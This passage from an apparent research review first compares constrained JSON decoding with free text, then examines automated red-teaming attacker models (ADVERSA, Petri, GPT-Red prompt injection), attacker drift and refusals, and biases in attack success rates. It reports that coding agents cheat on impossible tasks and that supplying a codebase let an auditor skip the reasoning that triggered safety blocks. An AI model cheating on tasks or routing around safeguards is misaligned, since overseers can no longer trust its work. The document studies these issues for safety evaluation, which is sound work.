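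Kurt then reran the last-letter task with a prompt that described the JSON fields and included a worked example. Llama 3 8B scored 73 percent without a mask and 77 percent with one, a difference of only six correct answers out of 150 questions. The differences on the other two tasks were also small, so the rerun is better evidence that the mask did no harm than that it helped.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed Kurt's results for Llama but got a different result for GPT-4o-mini. On the object-swapping task, it scored 95.1 percent in prose and 89.8 percent in constrained JSON. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7 and 65.9 percent. Strict masking can't be the only cause of the loss, because JSON produced through OpenAI's function calling, which often broke the format and needed retries, also scored lower than prose,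 at 79.7 percent without examples and 69.5 percent with them.

Tam and colleagues mostly compared prose with JSON, while Kurt compared JSON with and without a mask. The first comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to ask for JSON, and the second to someone whose software already requires it.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including five base models and six instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow requests. They conclude that format constraints often help base models and often hurt instruction-tuned ones when they have to write an answer instead of choosing one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a passage.

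| Model | Base, free | Base, constrained | Tuned, free | Tuned, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 | 59.6 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek | 75.9 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4 | 58.1 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0 | 38.0 | 59.4 | 50.6 |
| Phi-3 | not tested | not tested | 72.8 | 63.2 |

All six tuned models did worse with the constraint. Only two of the five base models did better with it, and the other three lost more than their tuned versions. Two of the five base models also improved on an instruction-following test, so the claim about base models is weaker than it sounds.

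The scoring may also exaggerate the losses. A reply counted as correct if the right phrase appeared anywhere in its 64 tokens, which favours a model that quotes a long stretch of the passage over one that fills in a short field.

In another task, writing short biographies, five of the six tuned models got a larger share of their facts right when constrained to JSON. Llama's share rose from 36.4 to 46.7 percent, but its biographies became much less informative, as the average number of facts fell from 103 to 45.

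To explain the losses, Schall and de Melo looked at SQuAD questions that a model answered correctly in prose but incorrectly in JSON. The first token in the JSON answer field generally had a lower probability than the first answer token in prose. They conclude that the constraint forces models away from their most likely wording and into less likely choices.

This is consistent with forced prefixes doing harm, but it is weak evidence that they cause the errors. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, and the comparison includes only cases where the JSON answer was wrong. Prose replies can also begin with a predictable word such as "The," whereas the JSON field has to begin with the answer. A fairer test would include cases where JSON was right and prose was wrong.

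### When a mask can't lower the score

*Constrained Decoding*, a reassessment published by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues in October 2026, proves that a mask can't make a correct answer less likely if two conditions hold. The prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without the mask, and the mask must allow the correct answer. Masking divides the probability of every valid text by its feasible masses, none of which is greater than 1, so it can't lower the probability of the correct answer. If a model writes the correct answer 60 percent of the time and the feasible masses multiply to 0.8, the mask raises this to 75 percent.

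The same argument applies when the reply includes its own reasoning. The mask moves probability from invalid replies to valid ones, some of which are wrong. In the proof, every invalid reply counts as a failure, even "The answer is 14" when the program expects JSON. If a person or a flexible parser could have used that reply, the mask may do harm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested open models on several tasks, including the last-letter task. In one set-up, the model reasoned inside a JSON field. In another, it reasoned freely and gave only the final answer in JSON. The second set-up follows *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), which proposes turning on the mask only after the model produces a trigger token. The table gives the last-letter scores in percent. For this task, the masks also required exactly four letters.

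| Model | Reasoning in JSON, no mask | Reasoning in JSON, mask | Free reasoning, no mask | Free reasoning, mask on answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 95.7 |

The mask helped in every row, as expected from the proof. Some of the largest gains reflect strict scoring, because the researchers counted correct JSON as a failure if the model wrapped it in the markers that chatbots put around code. Many programs would strip those markers.

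The four-letter rule accounts for much of the rest. When Llama could reason freely, a mask that enforced only the JSON format left its score at 53.6 percent, and adding the rule raised it by 17.4 points. In one reply, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya," and the rule made it write "oyaa." In another, the rule removed the spaces from "h e n e," which ordinary code could also have done.

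Llama scored 2 percent when it reasoned in JSON with a mask, while Kurt got 77 percent from Llama 3 8B on the same task, also with a mask and a reasoning field. Kurt's prompt included a solved example in the required format, and the prompt that produced the 2 percent score had no examples. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that results from a single JSON prompt are weak evidence about JSON in general.

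### Whether the prompt or the mask is to blame

Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the loss in JSON to the prompt and the requested format, while Reddy and colleagues attribute it to the mask that enforces the format. On MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, Reddy and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model answered 76.0 percent of the problems correctly with a plain prompt, 70.8 percent when the prompt described the JSON format, and 47.6 percent when a mask enforced it. The mask also caused most of the loss in the other five models.

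The two findings are compatible because Reddy and colleagues scored this comparison only on whether the answer was correct. Their main results also require valid JSON, and by that stricter standard the same model scored 47.0 percent when prompted without a mask. If the prompts were equivalent, the unmasked model gave the right answer in the wrong format on roughly 24 percent of the problems. The mask made nearly all replies valid but hardly raised the strict score, so many of those right answers must have become wrong answers in valid JSON.

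A program that can recover answers from badly formatted text would therefore do much better without this mask, while one that rejects such text would do about equally well with or without it.

In some other tests, the mask lowered the strict score. On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.1 percent with prompting and 86.4 percent with the mask. The proof shows that the mask can't lower the strict score, except by chance, when the prompt, the output limit and the accepted format are all the same. One of these probably differed. For example, the mask may have been stricter than the program that checked the replies.

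### Masks that forbid correct code

A mask can also block answers that are correct and properly formatted. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) explains such failures by comparing the programs the model tends to write, the programs the user wants and the programs the mask allows. Problems arise when the mask blocks a program that the user wants and the model would otherwise have written.

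Researchers tested a mask that blocks both syntax and type errors in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks what kind of data each variable holds. Across six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, the generated programs passed their tests more often without the mask in nearly every setting. At low temperature, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3 percent of the HumanEval programming problems without the mask and 72.3 percent with it. The programs it wrote with the mask also compiled less often, partly because some were cut off by time or token limits.

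The mask doesn't support some valid TypeScript features, such as calling a function that the program defines further down. When Gemma 2 2B had to count palindromes without the mask, it called isPalindrome, a function it defined later in the program. With the mask, it wrote "is", but the mask blocked the rest of the name, so it wrote isNaN, an existing function that checks whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

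The mask's checker rejected 982 (23 percent) of 4,231 compiled programs that Gemma had written without the mask.

Training can make a model's output fit the mask better. Biagiola and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward programs that the checker accepted, whether or not they solved the problem. Qwen's masked score on HumanEval rose from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, still below its unmasked score of 82.0 percent. The gap between Gemma's masked and unmasked scores nearly closed, but mainly because its unmasked score fell from 35.7 to 32.8 percent.

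The other remedy is a mask that allows all valid output. The researchers tried this with TOML, a configuration file format simple enough to be described by a complete grammar. Exact matches with the reference answers rose from 31.3 to 48.1 percent for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3 to 41.3 percent for Qwen2.5 32B. Matches stayed at 62.5 percent for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer model with 80 billion parameters that rarely made syntax errors.

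They then removed features from the grammar one at a time. Forbidding comments made almost no difference, but forbidding the optional space before an equals sign cut Qwen3-Coder-Next's score from 62.5 to 1.9 percent. Gemma's fell to 28.6 percent, while Qwen2.5's barely changed. The space has no meaning in TOML, but a model that almost always writes it has to continue from text unlike its usual output on every line. Most of Qwen3-Coder-Next's runs hit the 60-second limit, so some might have succeeded with a longer one.

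### Writing a draft first

If a model answers better in prose but the software needs JSON, the model can write both. In Reddy and colleagues' method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first writes a draft with no format constraint. The program then adds the draft to the context, and the same model or a smaller one writes the final reply under the format constraint.

When its output was constrained without a draft, the model solved 3(2x − 1) = 81 incorrectly, giving 27 a probability of 0.46 instead of answering 14. Its other candidates included 28. Since 2x − 1 is 27 and 2x is 28, these answers suggest that the model could not finish the calculation before it had to answer. With a draft in the context, the probability of 14 was close to 1.

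A draft also makes the format's own tokens more likely, which raises the feasible mass. Reddy and colleagues think this is why the method works. The equation can't be used to test that explanation, because the draft also supplies the missing calculation. In their larger mathematics tests, the JSON format included a list of steps, so the directly constrained model did have room to reason. The table shows the percentage of replies that were both correct and valid.

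| Model size (parameters) | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with draft | MATH500, direct | MATH500, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 49.4 | 73.9 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 73.2 | 84.5 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 81.6 | 91.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8 billion | 80.9 | 83.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14 billion | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Across all six models and four tests, the average rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent. Two of the tests required algebraic expressions and logical formulas, and the gains on the formulas were mostly small.

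The second pass takes extra time. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model took 1.57 minutes with direct constraint and 1.78 minutes with drafts, an increase of 13 percent. For the smallest model, the increase was 36 percent. Free writing took the 7-billion-parameter model only 0.15 minutes, but none of that output was in the required format.

Some of the improvement comes from generating more tokens. When both methods were limited to 600 tokens in total, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only 3.4 points on MATH500, compared with 23.2 in the main results. That limit, half of which was for the draft, may be too short for hard problems. The 1-billion-parameter model still gained 9.4 points with a limit of 900 tokens.

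The method also depends on the draft being right, and the second pass can turn a correct draft into a wrong answer. In the four models that Reddy and colleagues checked, 73 to 84 percent of correct drafts led to a correct final answer, compared with at most 3.3 percent of wrong drafts. The second pass rewrites the steps as well as the answer, so asking for the answer alone might prevent some of these errors.

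Turning on the mask partway through a single reply takes less computation. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens and never did worse than the same prompt without a mask. Reddy and colleagues had less success with a small DeepSeek reasoning model, which scored 63.2 percent on MATH500 without a required format and 51.2 percent when a mask applied only to its answer. When a different model converted its drafts, the score was 62.6 percent. Because this comparison changed both the model and the method, the lower score with the mask may only mean that the DeepSeek model was bad at writing JSON.

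### What decides the outcome

A good mask can help small models most because they make the most format errors. A bad mask can still hurt a large model, as when a single space caused Qwen3-Coder-Next's performance to collapse. Training on code didn't reliably help either, since both versions of DeepSeek-Coder lost more than ten points on SQuAD. None of these studies tested the frontier models of late 2026, which may have been trained on much more structured output.

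Format constraints can harm answers when the prompt doesn't specify the required format. When Schall and de Melo applied the JSON mask but still prompted for an ordinary answer, the base version of Mistral's score on SQuAD fell from 71.5 to 4.6 percent. The tuned version's score fell only from 73.7 to 70.9 percent, and Phi-3's improved. Adding worked examples to the prompt also helped constrained models more than unconstrained ones.

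On problems that take several steps, the model should reason before it answers, usually outside the required format. Adding a reasoning field to the format isn't always enough. When Schall and de Melo added a "thinking" field before the answer, all 11 models did worse on SQuAD, and Phi-3 fell from 63.2 to 36.8 percent. However, SQuAD requires little reasoning, and if the 64-token limit still applied, the explanations may have left too little room for the answers.

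Dictating how a model starts its reasoning has mixed results. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step," some GSM8K scores rose by about two points, but Qwen3.5 4B's score on competition mathematics fell from 62.2 to 55.6 percent.

A restrictive grammar helps if it removes only wrong answers, as the four-letter rule did, but it can hurt if it removes the model's usual way of giving a right one. Qwen3.5 4B was 94.6 percent accurate when Nguyen and colleagues had it label film reviews as "positive" or "negative." When the mask allowed only substitutes for those two words, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing," accuracy fell to 85.8 percent, although the model could still express either verdict.

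## Language models as automated attackers in safety tests

Before releasing a language model, developers try to make it misbehave, a practice called red teaming. A human red-teaming exercise usually costs $50,000 to $150,000 or more, according to *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025). An attacker model automates this work. It is a language model that writes test messages to another model, the target, reads the replies and tries again.

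Besides cost, another reason to use an automated attacker is that models have far more possible behaviours than researchers can test by hand, according to Anthropic's *Petri*, which introduced an open-source testing tool in October 2025. Anthropic had already used automated auditors for the safety reports on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute tested Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of the tool.

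Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, describes an auditor model that receives a short "seed instruction" on what to test. The auditor invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools the target model calls. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript. An audit lasts up to 30 turns by default, and the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach.

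An attacker has to keep the same objective throughout the conversation, however the target responds. If the target refuses, the attacker's context then contains reasons to stop. If the target is friendly, the easiest continuation is a friendly reply. Chatbot training encourages a model to respond helpfully to its partner's latest message, which often conflicts with the attacker's objective.

### ADVERSA's attacker

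Ordinary chatbots often refuse to write attacks; GPT-4 refused about 85 percent of such requests in Owiredu-Ashley's early tests. For *ADVERSA*, published in March 2026, Owiredu-Ashley therefore fine-tuned an attacker from the 70-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.1. Training took about ten hours on one graphics processor and used QLoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The 10,724 training examples came from three public collections of harmful requests and from synthetic data, some of it written by GPT-4o-mini.

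The main experiment had five objectives and three targets: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker pursued each objective in one conversation with each target, for a total of 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The three target models also acted as judges, rating every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). An attack succeeded if at least two judges gave a 4 or 5. The attacker saw the whole conversation but not the scores.

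Four attacks succeeded, three in the first round and one in the second. The other 11 conversations ran for all ten rounds, so the experiment has no example of an attack that worked after many rounds.

The attacker drift described earlier appeared in preliminary runs, not in this experiment. It began after about 15 turns and ended in thank-you messages by turns 20 to 30. Owiredu-Ashley doesn't report how many preliminary runs there were or how many drifted, so we can't calculate a drift rate.

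### Two fixes and three refusals

Before the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit from 30 turns to 10 and added an instruction telling the attacker that it had a limited number of turns and must never compliment the target or mirror its tone.

Because the experiment introduced the instruction and the 10-turn limit together, it can't show whether the instruction works. Drift had begun only after about 15 turns, so the limit alone would probably have prevented most of it. Testing the instruction would take 30-turn runs with and without it. Its effect might also fade, because it is mostly a rule against doing something, and in the study of omission constraints models followed such rules much less as conversations went on.

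In the main experiment, the attacker still refused three times to write an attack. Each time, the software recorded a lost round and sent nothing to the target. All three refusals came in conversations with Gemini, two under one malicious-code objective and one under another. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training.

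That is plausible, but three refusals are too few to show it. The 15 conversations had 115 rounds, 41 of them with Gemini. If refusals occurred at random, all three would involve the same target about 12 percent of the time. The paper also overstates the loss by describing the three refusals as 3 of Gemini's 10 possible attack turns, when they were 3 of 41 rounds, or about 7 percent.

Owiredu-Ashley says the two changes reduced the attacker's failures without eliminating them, but gives no refusal count for the preliminary runs. Software can easily detect a refusal because the attacker openly stops, but an attacker that drifts keeps sending fluent messages, so the conversation looks like a completed test.

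### Testing the explanation

Owiredu-Ashley attributes the attacker's drift to training on single prompts, where everything in the context was adversarial. In a long conversation, more and more of the context is the target's articulate text, which is polite even when it refuses. On this account, that text gradually shifts the attacker towards the same tone.

The paper lacks a comparison attacker and doesn't report how many of the 10,724 training examples came from its generator of multi-turn attacks. If many did, the attacker had some practice with conversations, and lack of practice is a weaker explanation. The paper cites *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) for the degradation itself, but the method and main experiments in *COLD-Attack* concern constrained generation and report no such effect.

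Single-prompt attack training isn't necessary for this kind of failure, since the business agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied echoed their partners without it. They argue that a human participant normally keeps a conversation on course, and that two models talking to each other lack this help. An attacker model and its target also have no human in their conversation. Single-prompt training could still make the problem worse or make it start sooner.

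Another possible cause is that the attacker reverted to its original role as an assistant. QLoRA left the model's original parameters unchanged and added a fairly small set of new ones, so a conversation that looks like ordinary chat might bring the old behaviour back. The timing is hard to explain this way, because GPT-4o often abandoned the user's role in its second message, while this attacker lasted about 15 turns. Fine-tuning may have delayed the reversion. In a short test by Naous and colleagues, training on user messages kept even a former assistant in the user's role.

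The one drifted message that the paper quotes doesn't show whether the model had returned to the assistant's role. It thanks the target and praises its perspective, as either an assistant or a satisfied user might. It offers no help or advice, which would be the clearest signs of an assistant.

The third possibility is that the objective lost influence as the conversation moved further from the system prompt. Kenneth Li and colleagues saw models stop following their instructions within eight rounds, so 15 turns would be long enough for this to happen. This would explain why the attacker lost its objective, but not why it became courteous instead. The target's tone or the attacker's assistant training would have to explain that.

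The attacker's own messages could have kept the drift going, whatever started it. After a few polite replies, the most likely continuation is another polite reply, much as wrong totals led to more wrong totals in the self-conditioning experiments.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could test the three explanations by editing conversations in which the attacker had drifted by turn 20, because each explanation implies a different result. They would change one part of the history and have the attacker write only its next message. People who don't know which version they are reading would then judge whether the message still pursues the objective.

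Three edits would give a different pattern for each explanation:

| Edit to the history | Single-prompt training | Role reversion | Fading instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the target's courteous replies with flat refusals of the same length | Objective returns | Objective returns | Little change |
| Keep only the latest exchange, with its courteous reply | Objective returns | Drift remains | Objective returns |
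| Repeat the objective just before the next message | Little change | Little change | Objective returns |

The short history is the most useful test because one courteous exchange shouldn't be enough to cause drift if drift comes from accumulated text, but it might be if drift comes from role reversion. Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's position along the assistant direction depended heavily on the latest message supports the second prediction. In this test, the researchers would also have to replace the attacker's own message in the exchange with one from early in the conversation. Otherwise, the attacker might continue its own polite style.

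The third edit needs a comparison with neutral text of the same length in the same place. Even then, a recovery would be only moderate evidence that the instruction had faded, since a reminder can also help with problems that have other causes. If the reminder made no difference, that would be stronger evidence against fading.

Edited histories can themselves be strange, as the conversations full of "Acknowledged" were. Another control should therefore replace the target's replies with equally courteous ones from another conversation about the same objective. If this changes the attacker's behaviour, the editing itself is having an effect. To measure how much the attacker's own drift contributes to further drift, a separate edit could replace all of its polite messages with earlier ones that still pursued the objective, leaving the target's replies unchanged.

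Because researchers can run the attacker on their own machines, they can also measure its preferences without waiting for it to write anything. For a history h, they would choose a message g that pursues the objective and a courteous message c of the same length, and calculate

L(h) = log p(g | h) − log p(c | h)

If the courteous message is 20 times as likely as the one that pursues the objective, L is about −3.0. If an edit makes the message that pursues the objective five times as likely as the courteous one, L rises to about 1.6, so the effect of the edit is about 4.6. The calculation should use many pairs of messages, because the likelihoods in a single pair could differ for other reasons, such as an unusual word in one message.

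The experiment would need more conversations than *ADVERSA* had. Detecting a fall in drift from 50 to 30 percent, with the usual 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, would take about 93 separate conversation histories for each version. This is feasible because each history requires only one new message.

The most direct test of Owiredu-Ashley's proposed remedy would be to train a second attacker on the same objectives but in long conversations. This would identify the cause of drift less clearly than the edits would, because the training could familiarise the attacker with long histories, strengthen its role and teach it to keep following its instruction all at once. The edits are therefore the better first step for finding out why drift happens, though anyone who just needs a better attacker should start with the new training.

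### What purpose-built training changes

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that another model reads during a task.

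The method is self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of target models train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the targets earn one for resisting and finishing their original tasks. Attacks that break the rules of the exercise earn nothing. As the targets improve, the attacker has to find new approaches.

GPT-Red did well in settings that weren't part of its training. In scenarios from a public competition, it found working attacks more often than human red-teamers or GPT-5.5 did. After practising on a simulation, it also achieved all three of its goals against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

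In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to break a coding agent in ten held-out scenarios. Each model worked in one long session, choosing the order of the scenarios and applying lessons from earlier attempts. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. This suggests that training improves persistence, or at least the ability to do something useful with more time. But Wallace and colleagues report only successes against tokens used, so we don't know whether GPT-5.5 lost track of its objective or had no good attacks left to try.

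The attacker's performance also depended on how it was trained. Early versions performed poorly. When the attacker trained against a single target, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When only the attacker trained, it did well against the target it knew but worse against others. An attacker can therefore be out of distribution even in a short conversation if its target is unfamiliar.

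GPT-Red doesn't show whether training prevents drift in long conversations. Wallace and colleagues say that it has had less training on multi-turn attacks than on other kinds. It also usually works differently from *ADVERSA*'s attacker. It sends each attempt through a software tool and receives the target's response as a tool result, so it can keep acting as an assistant working for a developer instead of playing the user in a chat. Petri's auditor also reaches its target through tool calls. This arrangement probably makes role reversion less of a problem, but a fair test would give the same attacker the same replies both as tool results and as chat messages.

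A history of failed attempts in the context doesn't always harm a model, and it can help an automated attacker, especially when the attacker can learn something from each failure. Wallace and colleagues tested this using an internal OpenAI model with no special attack training as the attacker. It succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier attempts than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

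A weaker attacker can fail without drifting. Si Chen and colleagues tested two attack methods, their own and an earlier one, against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in conversations of at most five turns. When they changed the attacker from Qwen2.5-72B to the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, their own method's success rate fell from 87 to 51 percent and the earlier method's fell from 80 to 34 percent.

GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote less effective messages and misjudged its progress. It sometimes classified partial compliance as refusal, and it made this mistake more often when the text was long or complex. Such an attacker still has its objective but may abandon an approach that is working. This could look like drift, so a study of drift should record the attacker's assessments of its progress as well as its messages.

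Si Chen and colleagues' method also gives the attacker a compact record of its progress instead of a growing transcript, which should reduce both length problems and imitation of the target. The compact record had no visible benefit by itself in their five-turn tests. Without its learning features, the method succeeded 80 percent of the time, as did the earlier method, which used the full history. Five turns is probably too few for the difference to matter.

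### Goal loss in automated auditing tools

The main auditing tools monitor their auditors, but mostly for realism. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a classifier checks each auditor message and flags any that seem implausible for rewriting, because a target that detects the test may behave better than usual. The developers also read transcripts and revise the seed instruction if the auditor didn't behave as expected. They describe unrealistic behaviour by the auditor but don't report how often it loses track of its objective.

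Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They had two judge models rate how well each audit kept to its seed instruction, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, ordinary 30-turn audits averaged about 0.88, which is a good score for conversations as long as the ones in which *ADVERSA*'s attacker drifted.

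The average score of 0.88 could still hide some failures. Nearly all audits might have strayed slightly, or most might have been perfect and about one in eight useless. Each rating also covers a whole audit, so an auditor that lost track of its objective in the last few turns might still score well. The researchers didn't check these ratings against human ones.

They also gave the auditor 235 turns, prevented it from stopping before it had used them all, and let it return to earlier points in the conversation. Each new attempt from an earlier point started another branch. The table shows the range of average scores across three targets.

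| Part of the audit | Score for keeping to the seed instruction |
|---|---|
| First branch | 0.85–0.88 |
| Second branch | 0.68–0.81 |
| Third branch | 0.55–0.71 |
| Fourth and later branches | about 0.43–0.52 |

Ahlqvist and colleagues offer two other explanations for what looks like severe drift. Later branches often contain only part of an audit, and an auditor that has already done what the seed asked may try other things. It wasn't allowed to stop, so it had to fill the remaining turns. *ADVERSA*'s attacker, by contrast, gave up an objective it hadn't achieved.

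The first branches are better evidence about the effect of length, because they were typically 3.5 to 6 times as long as the ordinary audits, in words. The auditor still followed its instructions almost equally well in them, so a long conversation doesn't by itself make this auditor lose its objective. Sonnet 4.6 is much newer than Llama 3.1, though, and it worked through tools, so we can't tell which difference kept it on task.

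Text from another model did make the auditor stray from its instructions. To make audits more realistic, Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the target criticise each planned message before the auditor sent it. When GPT-5.5 was the target, the adherence score fell from 0.88 to 0.73. For ten seed instructions with especially large drops, they then replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Replacing the critic restored much of the lost adherence, but replacing the target or the model that chose between drafts didn't help.

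GPT-5.5's criticism mentioned the specific purpose of the audit only about 9 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 also often supplied a finished rewrite, but forbidding this didn't improve adherence, so adherence seems to have depended on the content of the advice. This is the best controlled evidence that text that omits an auditor's objective can draw the auditor away from it. However, the auditor was supposed to follow the criticism, whereas an attacker isn't instructed to follow its target's tone.

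Auditors can also perform badly without losing track of their objective. *AuditBench* (2026) tests agents that look for hidden behaviours in other models. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a text-completion tool, the agents never used it. When they could read transcripts from Petri, they questioned the target model about a third as often as agents without any extra tools, and half of the agents used their questions to follow up ideas from those transcripts. They found some behaviours that way but missed others that they would normally have found.

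Background material given to an auditor can change its results a great deal. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri audits of up to 60 turns to see how often coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks. For one pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor transcripts of the target's past behaviour raised the average cheating score from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor only the summary of a related research paper produced most of this kind of increase. In some pairings, a sample codebase lowered the average score, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3. The study doesn't report how often auditors lost track of their objective during the audits.

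Refusals still affect newer attackers. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor in tests of compliance with harmful requests, OpenAI's safeguards flagged its work as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked it. This happened when the auditor had no extra material and when it had the transcripts, but not when it had the codebase. Slater and colleagues suggest that the ready-made codebase let the model skip a reasoning step that had triggered the safeguards. In a separate audit, Grok 4.5 wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the software never ran them and the judges had no audit to review.

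## How attacker failures bias measured safety

When an attacker model refuses to write an attack, or thanks its target instead, the target has nothing to resist in that round. A test that checks only for compliance still counts the round as a successful defense. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of conversations in which the target complied at least once. Rounds without an attack lower that rate and make the target look safer than it is.

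### A model of lost rounds

Suppose that in each of T rounds the attacker sends a real attack with probability r, and that a real attack succeeds with probability p. Each round then succeeds with probability rp, and the measured rate is

ASR = 1 − (1 − rp)^T

| Chance that a real attack succeeds (p) | Attacker's behaviour | Rounds | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Always attacks (r = 1) | 10 | 40% |
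| 0.05 | Attacks in 70% of rounds (r = 0.7) | 10 | 30% |
| 0.06 | Always attacks | 10 | 46% |
| 0.06 | Attacks in 70% of rounds | 10 | 35% |
| 0.05 | Always attacks | 30 | 79% |
| 0.05 | Stops for good after round 15 | 30 | 54% |

Lost rounds can also reverse a ranking. A target with p = 0.06 is more vulnerable than one with p = 0.05. But if the attacker works in only 70 percent of rounds against the first target and in every round against the second, their scores are 35 and 40 percent, and the first looks safer. With no lost rounds against the second target, the ranking reverses whenever r against the first is below 0.05/0.06, or about 0.83. An attacker could well fail more often against one target than another, since its failures may depend on what the target writes.

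The success rate alone isn't enough to determine p, because r and p appear in the formula only as a product. A perfect attacker (r = 1) with p = 0.035 and a faulty one (r = 0.7) with p = 0.05 both succeed about 30 percent of the time. If the test also records that r was 0.7, we can solve for p. The product rp is 1 − (1 − 0.3)^(1/10), or about 0.035, and dividing it by 0.7 gives a p of about 0.05.

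Unequal numbers of attempts have distorted published comparisons too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported success rates of 89 percent for one attack method and 31 percent for another. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1 percent chance per attempt gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success. A faulty attacker creates the same kind of inequality by accident, since two targets can both be scheduled for ten rounds while one faces only about seven attacks.

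### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that p is the same in every round and for every request, that rounds are independent, and that an off-task message neither succeeds nor helps a later attack. *ADVERSA*'s results don't fit a constant p. Four of its 112 real attacks succeeded. Three of those successes came in the 15 opening rounds, where a constant rate would predict about 0.5, and none came after the second round. By rounds 6 to 10, the targets' compliance scores had mostly settled at 1 or 2 out of 5.

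If most successes come early, drift after round 15 prevents few of them, while a refusal in round 1 prevents many. The fall from 79 to 54 percent therefore illustrates a possible effect of drift rather than estimating its effect in Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary runs.

Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have p = 0.1 and the other half never succeed, so the average is still 0.05. Over 30 rounds, a working attacker scores 48 percent and one that stops after round 15 scores 40 percent, a much smaller loss than in the table. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests that have resisted N attempts shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α depends on the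 attacker, target and judge. This is much slower than the exponential decline with a constant p.

They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another with a single attempt but more successful with 15. However, their attempts are independent restarts, whereas each round of a conversation depends on the rounds before it.

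Some multi-turn attacks deliberately open with harmless conversation, and friendly off-task messages might also make a later attack more likely to work. If they do, counting every friendly round as lost would exaggerate the bias.

### Recounting ADVERSA

The attacker refused in three of 41 rounds, so Gemini 3.1 Pro faced 38 real attacks. That puts r, the share of rounds with a real attack, at about 0.93, whereas the paper's figure of 10 possible turns implies 0.7. If each real attack succeeds with probability p = 0.05, an r of 0.93 would lower the success rate over ten rounds from 40 to 38 percent, while an r of 0.7 would lower it to 30 percent.

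The paper also cautions that Gemini's rate isn't comparable with the others because Gemini had less exposure to attacks. But Gemini faced more real attacks in total than Claude Opus 4.6, because two of Claude's conversations ended with a successful attack after one round.

| Target | Conversations with a success | Rounds | Real attacks | Successes per real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 32 | 32 | 6.3% |
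| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 41 | 38 | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 5 | 42 | 42 | 2.4% |

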